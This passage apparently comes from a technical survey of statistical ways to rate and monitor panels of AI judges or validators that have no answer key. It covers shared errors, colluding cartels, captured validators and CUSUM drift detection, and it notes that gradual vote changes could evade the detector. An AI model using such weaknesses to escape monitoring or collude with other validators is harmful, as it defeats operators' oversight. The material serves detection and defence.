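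More data does not help if witnesses make the same mistakes. Suppose the true accuracies are still 90%, 80% and 60%, but witnesses 2 and 3 share some errors, so both are wrong on 12.5% of items instead of the 8% expected from independent mistakes. They now agree on 65% of items, and q₂₃ rises to 0.30. Their agreement with witness 1 does not change.

| | Witness 1 | Witness 2 | Witness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
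| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Estimate with independent errors | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Estimate when 2 and 3 share errors | 75% | 97% | 66% |

The best witness drops to second place, and witness 2 looks nearly perfect. EM would reach the same estimates from the same three agreement rates, since both methods rest on the same assumption. The operator would get no warning, because every estimate looks possible when witnesses 2 and 3 agree on 65% of the items. If they agreed on more than two-thirds, the formula would give witness 2 an accuracy above 100%, which would reveal the problem. Language models often make the same mistakes, so this is a serious weakness for AI panels.

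Differences in item difficulty have a similar effect, even when no witness copies another. Suppose three witnesses are each right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, with three easy items for every hard one. Their true accuracy is 85%. Because they tend to be right together on the easy items, each pair agrees on 80.5% of all items instead of the 74.5% expected if their errors were independent, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 89%. The ranking is unaffected here because all three witnesses have the same error rates.

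### Spectral methods for larger panels

A fourth witness lets us test the independence assumption. Four witnesses have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so under independence q₁₂q₃₄, q₁₃q₂₄ and q₁₄q₂₃ should all be equal. If witness 4 is right 70% of the time, each product is then 0.038. When witnesses 2 and 3 share errors as above, q₁₄q₂₃ rises to 0.096. The mismatch shows that independence fails, but we can't tell from it which witnesses share errors, because shared errors between witnesses 1 and 4 could produce the same agreement rates.

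Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, extend this reasoning to any number of witnesses. They code votes as +1 and −1 and calculate the covariance between every pair, a measure of how far the two vary together. For balanced items, this is q. In the independent example with three witnesses, the rows of the resulting table are 0.64, 0.48, 0.16; then 0.48, 0.36, 0.12; then 0.16, 0.12, 0.04. Every row is a multiple of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, which are the three values of 2p − 1. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix, and the pattern behind its rows is its leading eigenvector. Sorting the witnesses by their entries in that eigenvector ranks them by accuracy. (The numbers on the diagonal have to come from the fit, since a witness's agreement with itself says nothing about its accuracy.)

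The method also works when yes and no aren't equally common among the right answers, or when a witness does better on one answer than the other. It then measures balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, instead of accuracy, and every covariance between two witnesses is multiplied by 1 − b², where b is the share of right answers that are yes minus the share that are no. If 90% of the right answers are yes, the factor is 0.36, so the covariances shrink by nearly two-thirds. An operator who doesn't know b can still rank the witnesses but can't estimate their balanced accuracies.

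Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers voting on 600 items, with balanced accuracies spread between 30% and 80%. The method ranked the best classifier first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in more than 99%. They then used the eigenvector entries as voting weights and found that this method, the Spectral Meta-Learner, was more accurate than majority voting. It was also a safer starting point for EM, which refines its first guess step by step and can settle on a solution that is only the best of those nearby. They also tested 33 conventional machine-learning programs on 17 real datasets. On some datasets, many programs made identical errors and the covariance table no longer had the simple pattern, but EM still did at least as well from the spectral start as from the majority vote.

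The analysis also covers a cartel, a group of classifiers that try to agree on a target of their own instead of the truth. With enough data, the method gives the cartel zero weight if its target is unrelated to the right answers and the honest classifiers have the stronger signal. Each group's strength is the sum of (2p − 1)² over its members, where p is a member's accuracy, measured for the cartel against its own target. In simulations with 20 of 100 classifiers in the cartel, the weighted vote was nearly perfect, while majority voting was much less accurate.

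A panel of seven can fail to meet the condition. Five honest witnesses that are each right 80% of the time have a combined strength of 5 × 0.6² = 1.8, while two captured witnesses that always vote alike have a strength of 2. The leading eigenvector would therefore describe the pair and give the honest majority no weight.

### Penalties for disagreement

EM and the spectral ranking describe every witness by fixed error rates, but some annotators don't behave that way. They may answer the first few questions carefully and guess the rest, or choose the same answer for everything of a certain type. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proposes two algorithms that look for unusual patterns without assuming how a bad worker votes.

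The soft-penalty algorithm ignores items on which everyone agrees. On each remaining item, it divides a penalty of 1 equally among the workers who said yes and another penalty of 1 equally among those who said no. A worker's score is its average penalty over the contested items it voted on. In a 6–1 split, the dissenter receives 1 and each of the others 1/6. In a 4–3 split, the minority receive 1/3 each and the majority 1/4 each, so dissenters on a close item are penalized only slightly more than the majority.

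On the five-item matrix, G has the highest average penalty at 0.60, followed by D at 0.36, E at 0.25 and the other four near 0.20. D and E had identical records under peer-majority agreement, with three matches out of four. D's penalty is higher because it dissented alone on item 3, whereas G also dissented when E did on item 2. Penalising isolation makes sense if bad workers act separately, but if they coordinate, each one lowers the others' penalties.

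An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, proves that when there are no adversaries, more reliable workers receive lower soft penalties with high probability. The proof applies as the number of workers per item grows without limit, and a panel of seven is far from that limit. The 2017 paper adds results for workers who always give the same answer. The algorithm can separate them from honest workers only if enough of the crowd is honest, and the required share rises with how often that answer is correct.

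The hard-penalty algorithm assigns the full penalty of 1 to a single worker on each side of a contested item. It chooses these workers to spread the penalties as evenly as possible, and a worker's score is the number of penalties it receives. A worker who dissents alone always receives the penalty for that item. The 2017 paper introduces this version because coordinated adversaries can defeat the soft-penalty version, and it proves bounds on the damage that even well-informed adversaries can do.

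Spreading penalties evenly makes detection harder on a small panel where everyone votes on everything. On the five-item matrix, ten penalties are divided among seven witnesses. G must take two, for items 1 and 5, but the most even allocation also gives two each to two other witnesses, chosen arbitrarily. In general, each witness averages two penalties for every seven contested items, so a lone dissenter stands out only if it dissents alone more often than that. In the 400-item example, where the gap in agreement is six points, G would probably go unnoticed. The algorithm is better suited to large crowds in which some people label hundreds of items and others only a few. In the 2017 paper's simulations, it did better than the soft version when the bad workers had labelled many items, and in most cases worse when they had labelled few.

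### What the penalties achieved on human data

Jagabathula and colleagues tested both algorithms on five datasets, each labeled by between 66 and 386 human workers. The workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, which of two events came first, whether a document was relevant to a topic (two datasets) and whether a tweet was positive. They removed the worker with the highest penalty, recalculated the penalties, and repeated this up to ten times. They then ran six methods for combining the remaining labels and compared the results with known answers.

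The hard penalty improved accuracy by an average of 9.8% in relative terms, or about 6.6 percentage points. Most of this gain came from two methods that had failed badly on some datasets. One of them, KOS, which is designed for crowds where everyone labels the same number of items, improved by 30.2%. Simple majority voting improved by 3.7%, from an average accuracy of 78.8% to 81.7%, and EM improved by 3.4%. The soft penalty raised majority voting's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

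Even these smaller gains are optimistic, because each reported figure uses the number of removals, from one to ten, that worked best for that dataset and method. Finding that number required knowing the right answers. Across all ten settings, removing workers with the hard penalty reduced accuracy in 30% of cases and left it unchanged or better in the other 70%.

The removed workers included people who gave the same label more than 95% of the time and others whose labels had no relation to the right answers. But the algorithms also removed four workers in the tweet dataset who were accurate on one kind of tweet and inaccurate on the other. Jagabathula and colleagues suggest that these workers may simply have had a different view of what counts as positive. On a panel of AI witnesses, such flags could well be false alarms. In their simulations, when the bad workers always voted yes, 23% to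 30% of the ten workers removed were honest workers with an accuracy of at least 85%, which gives a rough rate of false alarms.

### Tests on language models

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested Dawid–Skene on panels of language-model judges. The main panel's five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, rated news summaries (SummEval), chat responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). Ahn combined their ratings in several ways and measured how closely each result matched the human ranking of the items, where 1 is a perfect match. Ahn's own method, also called AGORA, gives each judge one number for how sharply its ratings respond to quality and a set of thresholds for how it uses the scale.

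| Dataset | Items | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| SummEval | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| WMT22 | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

Dawid–Skene beat the plain average on the full datasets, but most of its advantage disappeared with 50 items. On 30 randomly chosen panels of five, it did worse than the plain average on all three datasets with 50 items. A five-point scale requires a table of 25 error rates for each judge, and with 50 SummEval items, 86% of the cells contained fewer than five observations. Yes/no votes require only two error rates per witness, so they should need fewer items. The spectral weights from Parisi and colleagues also beat the plain average on the two full datasets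 where Ahn tried them, though by less than Dawid–Skene.

Ahn then added up to eight fake judges that gave random ratings. On SummEval, the plain average fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and Dawid–Skene fell from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. Dawid–Skene therefore reduced the random judges' influence but did not remove it, at least with 50 items.

The result closest to flagging comes from AGORA, which assigns weights to judges without using human labels. Ahn compared the weights of 14 judges with how well each judge's ratings matched human ratings, and found rank correlations of 0.65 on SummEval, 0.82 on Topical-Chat and 0.66 on WMT22. Weights that correlate this well could help an operator decide which judges to examine first, but they could easily be wrong about an individual judge. Ahn did not set a threshold for flagging or measure how many false flags one would raise.

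*AGORA* cannot represent a judge that reverses its ratings, because it requires every judge's sensitivity to be positive. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) defends a similar choice. It argues that models of label-flipping suit random or malicious crowd workers, whereas language-model judges rarely act as adversaries and differ mainly in how well they detect small differences in quality. That assumption is reasonable for judges that an operator has chosen and controls, but poor for a panel whose members someone might bribe or take over. Ahn's own test shows some of the harm that can result. Adding two fake judges that mirrored the ratings of real ones lowered AGORA's score from 0.554 to 0.535 on SummEval and from 0.705 to 0.680 on Topical-Chat.

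Ahn's comparison does not include the spammer score or either penalty algorithm. The results above for those methods come from human annotators and simulations, and they do not show how often the methods would wrongly flag a language model.

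## Shared errors and groups that vote together

Most of the methods so far trust six witnesses over one, which makes sense if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of the seven witnesses is right on 80% of yes/no items, and G votes against the other six. With independent mistakes, G is right in only 1 of 1,025 such cases. Then suppose 5% of the items contain a trap, such as a popular misconception, and each witness has only a 10% chance of avoiding it. (To keep overall accuracy at 80%, each witness must be right on about 84% of the other items.) G is now right in about 1 of 21 such cases.

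A more accurate witness can even look worse than its peers. If G avoids nine traps in ten while its peers fall for nine in ten, its accuracy is about four points higher than theirs, but its agreement with the peer majority is about four points lower. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Models more accurate than the grader were graded too low because they lost credit wherever they were right and the grader was wrong. Less accurate models were graded too high because wrong answers they shared with the grader counted as right.

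Sometimes only a few witnesses are right. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Only one to three models were right on 22 questions (7%). Some of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a recent ruling, so a few of those right answers may have been luck.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

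A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as its correlated votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this number for nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3. Most of their developers have since released newer models.

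The nine models voted on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two short texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the model picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their majority label as the right answer. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the MNLI items.

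To measure shared errors, code each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and compute the correlation between every pair of judges. With k judges and a mean correlation of ρ,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula for n_eff comes from setting the variances of two averages equal. If each vote's error has variance v, the average of k equally correlated errors has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, and the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. The value of n that makes these equal is n_eff. On MNLI the mean correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Two judges that are each wrong on 32.5% of items would both be wrong on about 11% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 19% at a correlation of 0.39.

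Extra judges of the same kind add very little. As the number of judges k grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which is 2.56 here, so even a hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes. Five of the nine judges were already equivalent to 1.96 on average.

Kohli repeated the measurement on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, and simulated how accurate each panel's majority would be if its judges erred independently.

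| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority right | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. On the other 29, all nine were wrong, and a detector that compares votes had no divergence to flag. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong answers, so no model was right on 51 items in total. Independent judges with the same error rates would produce less than one such item on average.

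"Wrong" here means that a model differed from most of the annotators. Of the 51 items, 36 were in the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label won half of the annotators. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. A doubtful reference label also counts against all nine models at once, which raises the correlation. But doubtful labels can't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

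Pairs of models from different companies were only slightly less correlated, at 0.39 on average, than the two pairs from the same company, at about 0.44. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). The effective number fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best model from each family, and to 1.94 when the judges were asked to reason before answering, which also reduced the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference.

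Dawid–Skene did not recover the lost information either. Its accuracy on MNLI was 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote, and on AlphaNLI it was 0.8 points better. The MNLI result is what one might expect from the three-witness example, where shared errors favored the wrong witness.

Kohli also removed the judges one at a time. Removing Llama 4 Scout cost the panel the most independence, 0.13 effective votes, because its errors were the least like the others'. An operator who drops the model that least resembles its peers may therefore be dropping the most informative one. (The majority's accuracy barely changed without Scout, and it rose when any of six other models left.)

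### Panels with the same effective number

The effective number summarises average correlation, which does not determine how often all the witnesses fail together. He and Yu (2026) make this point about groups of AI validators in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. Two invented panels of seven show how much the rate of joint failure can differ between panels with the same average correlation. In panel 1, all the witnesses err on the same one item in 17, and on the rest each errs independently 15% of the time. In panel 2, half of the items are so easy that no witness errs, and on the other half each errs independently 40% of the time.

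| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each witness | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effective votes | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Majority wrong | 7.0% of items | 14.5% of items |
| All seven wrong | 5.9% of items | 0.08% of items |

Panel 1's majority is more accurate, but most of its wrong verdicts are unanimous. Panel 2's majority is wrong twice as often, but when it is, there is almost always a dissenter. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured 3.51 effective votes for ten open-weight judges and applies that figure to unanimous verdicts too. The paper is right that ten matching votes are worth much less than ten independent ones, but an operator can't use an average over all items to judge how far to trust the unanimous ones. That requires counting how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in the 90.9% figure for MNLI.

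### How common shared errors are

Other panels have similarly low effective numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations checking product labels had a mean error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Model family did matter here, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. *RoPoLL* (2026) calculated that a panel like its own could never be worth more than 1.4 to 2.0 votes, depending on the dataset. Those limits are probably too low because they are based on correlations between the judges' scores rather than their errors. Good judges' scores should correlate because they respond to the same differences in quality.

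Kim and colleagues used a different measure on a much larger set of models. Whenever two models both got a question wrong, they checked whether the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. (The measure is useless for yes/no items, because two witnesses that are both wrong always agree.)

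More accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 5.5 percentage points more often if one of them was a standard deviation more accurate, and 2.2 points more often if they had the same developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, shared developer and architecture mattered more than accuracy. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the accuracy effect, since two good models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. If the pattern is real, replacing weak witnesses with strong ones makes a panel more accurate but its remaining mistakes harder to detect.

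The Colombian law test, published in October 2026, shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. The majority of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues blame shared misconceptions, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That average is too high if it includes questions that only one model missed. The panel also contained some weak models, the worst of which was right on 57.7%, but weakness alone would not have lowered the vote's accuracy this far. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority on roughly 98% of questions.

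A majority vote sometimes matches or beats the best single model. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a tie on medical questions, with twelve models together scoring 88.0% and the best one 88.3%. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test on bioengineering, the five most accurate models together scored 91.1%, compared with 90.0% for the best alone. *SynthAVE*'s panel outperformed each of its judges despite being worth only 2.6 votes. An operator without an answer key also can't tell which model is best, so a vote can still be the sensible choice.

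### Looking for groups

An operator will want to know which witnesses, if any, share far more errors than the rest of the panel. Raw agreement is a poor guide. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions agree on about 81% of them, while two that are each right on 60% agree on about 41%. Clustering by raw agreement therefore mostly sorts models by skill. Manrique and colleagues saw this when their four most accurate models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, formed a tight cluster, and Claude Opus clustered with Gemini instead of with Claude Sonnet.

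To correct for this, the operator subtracts the agreement that accuracy and difficulty explain. In the earlier example with three witnesses and a mix of easy and hard items, these two factors produced 80.5% agreement between each pair. Suppose E and F have the same error rates as those witnesses but agree on 90% of 400 items. Their excess agreement is 9.5 points, or more than five standard errors. A panel of seven has 21 pairs, which puts the Bonferroni threshold at about three standard errors, so the excess for E and F is statistically significant. The operator calculates the excess for every pair and uses it to cluster the witnesses. The operator first joins the pair with the largest excess, then adds the next closest witness or group, and stops when the excess between the remaining groups is ordinary.

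The accuracies in this calculation should come from audit items. If the operator estimates them from the same votes, a large group that errs together will look accurate, and the subtraction will hide its shared errors.

A permutation test can replace the standard-error formula. It shuffles each witness's errors independently among items of the same difficulty. Every witness keeps its accuracy on easy and hard items, but any other link between witnesses disappears. After thousands of shuffles, the operator can see how much correlation comes from accuracy and difficulty alone. Kohli shuffled the MNLI errors 10,000 times, using human disagreement as the measure of difficulty. The mean correlation after shuffling was 0.060, and no shuffle came near the observed 0.391. To search for groups, the operator can record the highest correlation between any two witnesses in each shuffle and check whether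 a suspicious pair's correlation exceeds 95% of those maxima.

Both tests check whether witnesses err independently. Language models are already known not to, so with enough items almost every pair will fail. It is more useful to compare a pair with other pairs of honest models. The 36 pairs on MNLI had correlations between 0.16 and 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 36 values from a normal distribution is typically about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so this pair looks unremarkable.

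*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a finer correction for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it measures the share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer, among those that at least one gets wrong. The expected share depends on the two models' error rates and on how often the other 36 models, when wrong, choose the same wrong answer to each question. Suppose two models are wrong on 30% and 20% of questions. If they err independently, both are wrong on 13.6% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. If other models that err choose the same wrong answer half the time, the expected share is half of that, or 6.8%. An observed share of 20% then gives a corrected score of (0.20 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068) = 0.14.

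On a panel of seven, only five witnesses would remain to estimate the expected share, and some of them might belong to the group under investigation. The correction also discounts any misconception that the whole panel shares, because the other models make the same error. It can therefore detect a group within the panel, but it can't show that the whole panel votes as a group.

### Separating adversaries by their agreement rates

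*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method that needs no answer key. It uses only second moments, here the agreement rates between pairs of annotators. It assumes that honest annotators follow the Dawid–Skene model, while adversaries may coordinate in any way.

With K possible answers, an honest annotator's table of error rates, weighted by how common each answer is, contains K² numbers. Its agreement rate with any other annotator is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the other annotator's corresponding numbers. The honest annotators' columns in the table of agreement rates therefore lie in a space of at most K² dimensions, however many annotators there are. The adversaries' agreement rates with one another need not fit this pattern.

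The method first splits the observed table into a part with this simple pattern and a sparse remainder, which absorbs the diagonal and stray links between individual pairs. It then tries to write each annotator's column as a combination of a few others, and sorts the annotators into two groups by putting those whose columns help rebuild one another together. The agreement rates don't show which group is honest, so the operator has to assume the larger one is, or name one annotator they trust.

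Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method in simulations with 60 annotators and three possible answers. When adversaries gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest, the method identified them almost perfectly, and one trusted annotator was enough to keep it working when adversaries were the majority. Adversaries who imitated ordinary errors on the remaining items were harder to catch. When they made up 30% of the crowd and corrupted only a small share of items, the method put everyone in one group and detected nobody. The researchers also used six real datasets of human labels, but the adversaries in those were simulated too.

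Two of the method's assumptions fit AI panels badly. It needs more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of possible answers. That means at least five for yes/no items and at least ten for items with three answers, so a panel of seven could use it only for yes/no items and with at most two adversaries. The method also assumes that honest annotators err independently, which honest language models do not. It could place two honest models that share many errors in the "adversarial" group, and nobody has measured how often this would happen.

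### Collusion and common training

Suppose one of these methods finds that E and F share far more errors than any other pair. They might be the same model under two names, or two models trained on much the same data. They might have read the same false document, or one person might have bribed both operators. Any of these explanations could produce the same vote matrix, so no calculation on the matrix can distinguish between them.

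Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. This pair would top any list of suspected colluders, but a shared origin seems much more likely than collusion.

Even training history is only a partial guide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. This was higher than the average of 0.24 between different models, but far from the near-identity of Kim's pair. Tieman and Markou looked for traces of common origin in models' writing by compressing answers to open-ended prompts and measuring how much structure two models' texts shared. Pairs that shared less structure also shared fewer errors on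 unrelated tests, but the relationship was too weak (a rank correlation of −0.22) to establish whether any particular pair shares errors.

Matching votes from E and F are worth little more than one vote, whether the models agree because of a bribe or because they were trained on the same data. The operator can therefore give the pair less weight without accusing either of collusion. To accuse them, the operator would need evidence from outside the votes, such as who runs the two models or who gained from their shared errors.

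### The Honest Quorum Problem

The most serious failure occurs when a language model follows every rule of the voting procedure and still approves a change it should have rejected. The starting point for He and Yu is the theory of fault-tolerant computer networks, in which a group of machines approves a change once enough of them, called a quorum, have signed it. The classic theory allows for "Byzantine" machines, which can send false or conflicting messages and coordinate with each other, but it assumes that the other machines check each change correctly. That assumption is reasonable when the check is a fixed calculation, but it can fail when the checker is a language model.

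The Honest Quorum Problem arises when enough validators approve the same invalid change to certify it, even though each one proves its identity, answers on time, signs only one verdict and follows the protocol. In the paper's opening example, an operator asks to give a read-only account permission to write to a live system. Several AI validators read the same request and evidence, and a quorum approves the change although it breaks a rule meant to keep parts of the system separate. "Honest" here describes only how validators behave. The honest majority assumption also requires witnesses to be right more often than chance, and that requirement fails here.

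He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes and signatures can exclude this. Their argument extends the one about swapping yes and no in the vote matrix. The same votes, signatures and visible evidence can accompany either a valid change or an invalid one.

They also prove that adding copies of the same model doesn't help. If there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw makes every copy approve the same invalid change, and there are enough copies to form a quorum, then the chance of a wrong approval is at least 1%, whether there are five copies or fifty.

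Raising the number of required signatures helps only up to a point. With N validators, of which f may be Byzantine, let e be the largest number of honest validators likely to approve the same invalid change, and let u be the largest number likely to fail to approve a valid one. The threshold q has to satisfy q > f + e to stop invalid changes and q ≤ N − f − u to let valid ones through. He and Yu illustrate this with seven validators and f = 1, using assumed numbers instead of measurements. Seven copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2, would need a threshold of seven for safety, but the panel could count on only four signatures for a valid change, so no threshold works. A more varied panel with e = 2 and u = 1 works with exactly five signatures. (Four would satisfy both conditions above, but a third condition, which prevents two conflicting approvals, rules it out.)

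A detector that treats the majority as normal raises no flag when all the witnesses approve the invalid change. When one of them refuses, the detector counts the refusal against that witness. An operator who then removes or penalises witnesses for dissenting leaves a panel more likely to make the next shared error unanimously.

Escaping this requires information that doesn't come from the votes. Even then, one good source may not be enough if it counts as a single vote. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) replaced one judge's vote on computer code with the result of running tests on the code. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points on items where one vote decided the outcome. It did not rise on other items, because changing one vote cannot overturn a larger majority. The panel's effective number of votes did not measurably change.

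*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes treating agreement as a possible warning sign when judges tend to miss the same false claims, and checking risky approvals against evidence instead of accepting the vote. Audit items can show how often such approvals are wrong. If a panel makes no unanimous errors on 300 audit items, the operator can be 95% confident that its rate of unanimous errors on similar items is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million audit items without a unanimous error.

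## Detecting sudden changes in a witness or in the whole panel

An agreement rate averages over a witness's whole record, so it can hide a recent change. Suppose G matches the peer majority on 85% of its first 900 items and then, after an unannounced update, on only 70% of the next 100. Its overall rate is 83.5%, which is 1.3 standard errors below a norm of 85%, so the z-test would not flag it. To catch such a change, the operator has to look at the votes in the order they arrived.

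### One witness, the panel or the questions

A witness's agreement may fall because the witness, its peers or the questions have changed. A change in the questions is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, typical witnesses matched the majority on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, or 85% overall. If the share of easy items drops from three-quarters to half, average agreement falls to 75% even though no model has changed.

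A change in the peers can look like a change in G. If a provider updates the model behind three of G's six peers, the majority may move away from G while G votes as before. Agreement also won't fall if all seven witnesses switch to the same wrong answers, which may happen if they all rely on one search tool and it starts returning a forged document.

To separate these cases, the operator can regularly give every witness the same items, with the same wording and saved evidence, and compare each witness's answers with its own earlier ones. Some answers will change by chance. If a witness normally changes 4 of its 100 answers from one week to the next, the standard deviation is about 2, so 15 changes in a week would be a clear signal.

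| What changed | Agreement on new items | Answers to the fixed items |
|---|---|---|
| One witness | Usually falls for that witness | Change for that witness only |
| The whole panel | May fall, rise or stay the same | Change for most witnesses |
| The questions | Usually moves for most witnesses | Stay the same |

The saved evidence helps the operator tell whether the search tool caused a change. If the answers stay the same with the saved evidence but change with a fresh search, the tool has changed and the models have not. The operator can detect a change in a witness without knowing the right answers to the fixed items, but needs them to tell whether the witness got better or worse.

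### The CUSUM detector

Fixed items require extra queries, and a weekly run can miss a change for up to a week. Ordinary votes arrive all the time, and a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", can monitor such a stream. The statistician E. S. Page described it in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), a paper on industrial quality control.

The operator chooses two rates, the witness's normal agreement with the peer majority and a lower rate worth detecting. Let these be 85% and 70%. Each vote then gets a score, the logarithm of how much more likely that vote is at the lower rate than at the normal one:

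disagreement: ln(0.30 / 0.15) = +0.69

agreement: ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19.

The operator adds up the scores, resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen level:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score).

Starting from zero, the sequence disagree, disagree, agree, disagree produces sums of 0.69, 1.39, 1.19 and 1.89. Ten agreements in a row would then bring the sum back to zero. With the alarm at 7, even a witness that disagrees every time needs 11 votes to set it off.

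While the witness behaves normally, the average score is about −0.06, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After a fall to 70%, the average score is 0.30 × 0.693 − 0.70 × 0.194 = +0.072, and the sum takes about 7 / 0.072 = 97 votes to reach the alarm. Without the reset, 1,000 normal votes would leave the sum at about −61, and it would then take about 850 votes at the lower rate to get back to zero.

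Raising the alarm level h reduces false alarms but slows detection. With these scores, the average number of votes between false alarms is at least e^h, or about 1,100 for h = 7. The actual average for these two rates is much higher.

| Alarm level | Votes between false alarms, guaranteed average | Rough actual average | Votes to catch a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 3,300 | 69 |
| 7 | 1,100 | 25,000 | 97 |
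| 9 | 8,100 | 190,000 | 125 |

Raising the level by 2 multiplies the guaranteed gap between false alarms by more than seven and delays detection by only 28 votes. This is worthwhile when wrong votes do little harm, but if each vote settles a payout, 28 more bad votes may do more harm than an occasional false alarm. An operator who runs a separate sum for each of seven witnesses should expect false alarms about seven times as often.

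The method takes about 28 votes to detect a fall in agreement to 50% and about 250 to detect a fall to 75%. It becomes unreliable for smaller falls, because the average score is negative whenever agreement stays above 78%. An attacker who changes a witness's votes gradually could therefore escape detection.

The normal agreement rate should come from the witness's own past votes. In the 400-item example, G matched its peers 79% of the time. If that is its usual rate, a CUSUM set up for 85% would raise a false alarm about every 600 votes. The scores should also account for item difficulty. Suppose the fall to 70% is a fall from 95% to 80% on easy items and from 55% to 40% on hard ones. A disagreement then adds 1.39 to the CUSUM on an easy item but only 0.29 on a hard one, so a run of hard items no longer looks like a decline in the witness.

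### Checking after every vote

Rerunning an ordinary significance test as votes come in breaks its guarantee on the false alarm rate. A 5% test checked at ten evenly spaced points raises a false alarm about 19% of the time, and one repeated forever will eventually raise one.

Other tests remain valid however often the operator looks. One starts with M = 1, doubles it after each disagreement (0.30 / 0.15) and multiplies it by 0.82 after each agreement (0.70 / 0.85). If the witness's true agreement rate is still 85%, M has an expected value of 1 after any number of votes. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check M after every vote and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with a total false alarm risk of at most 5%.

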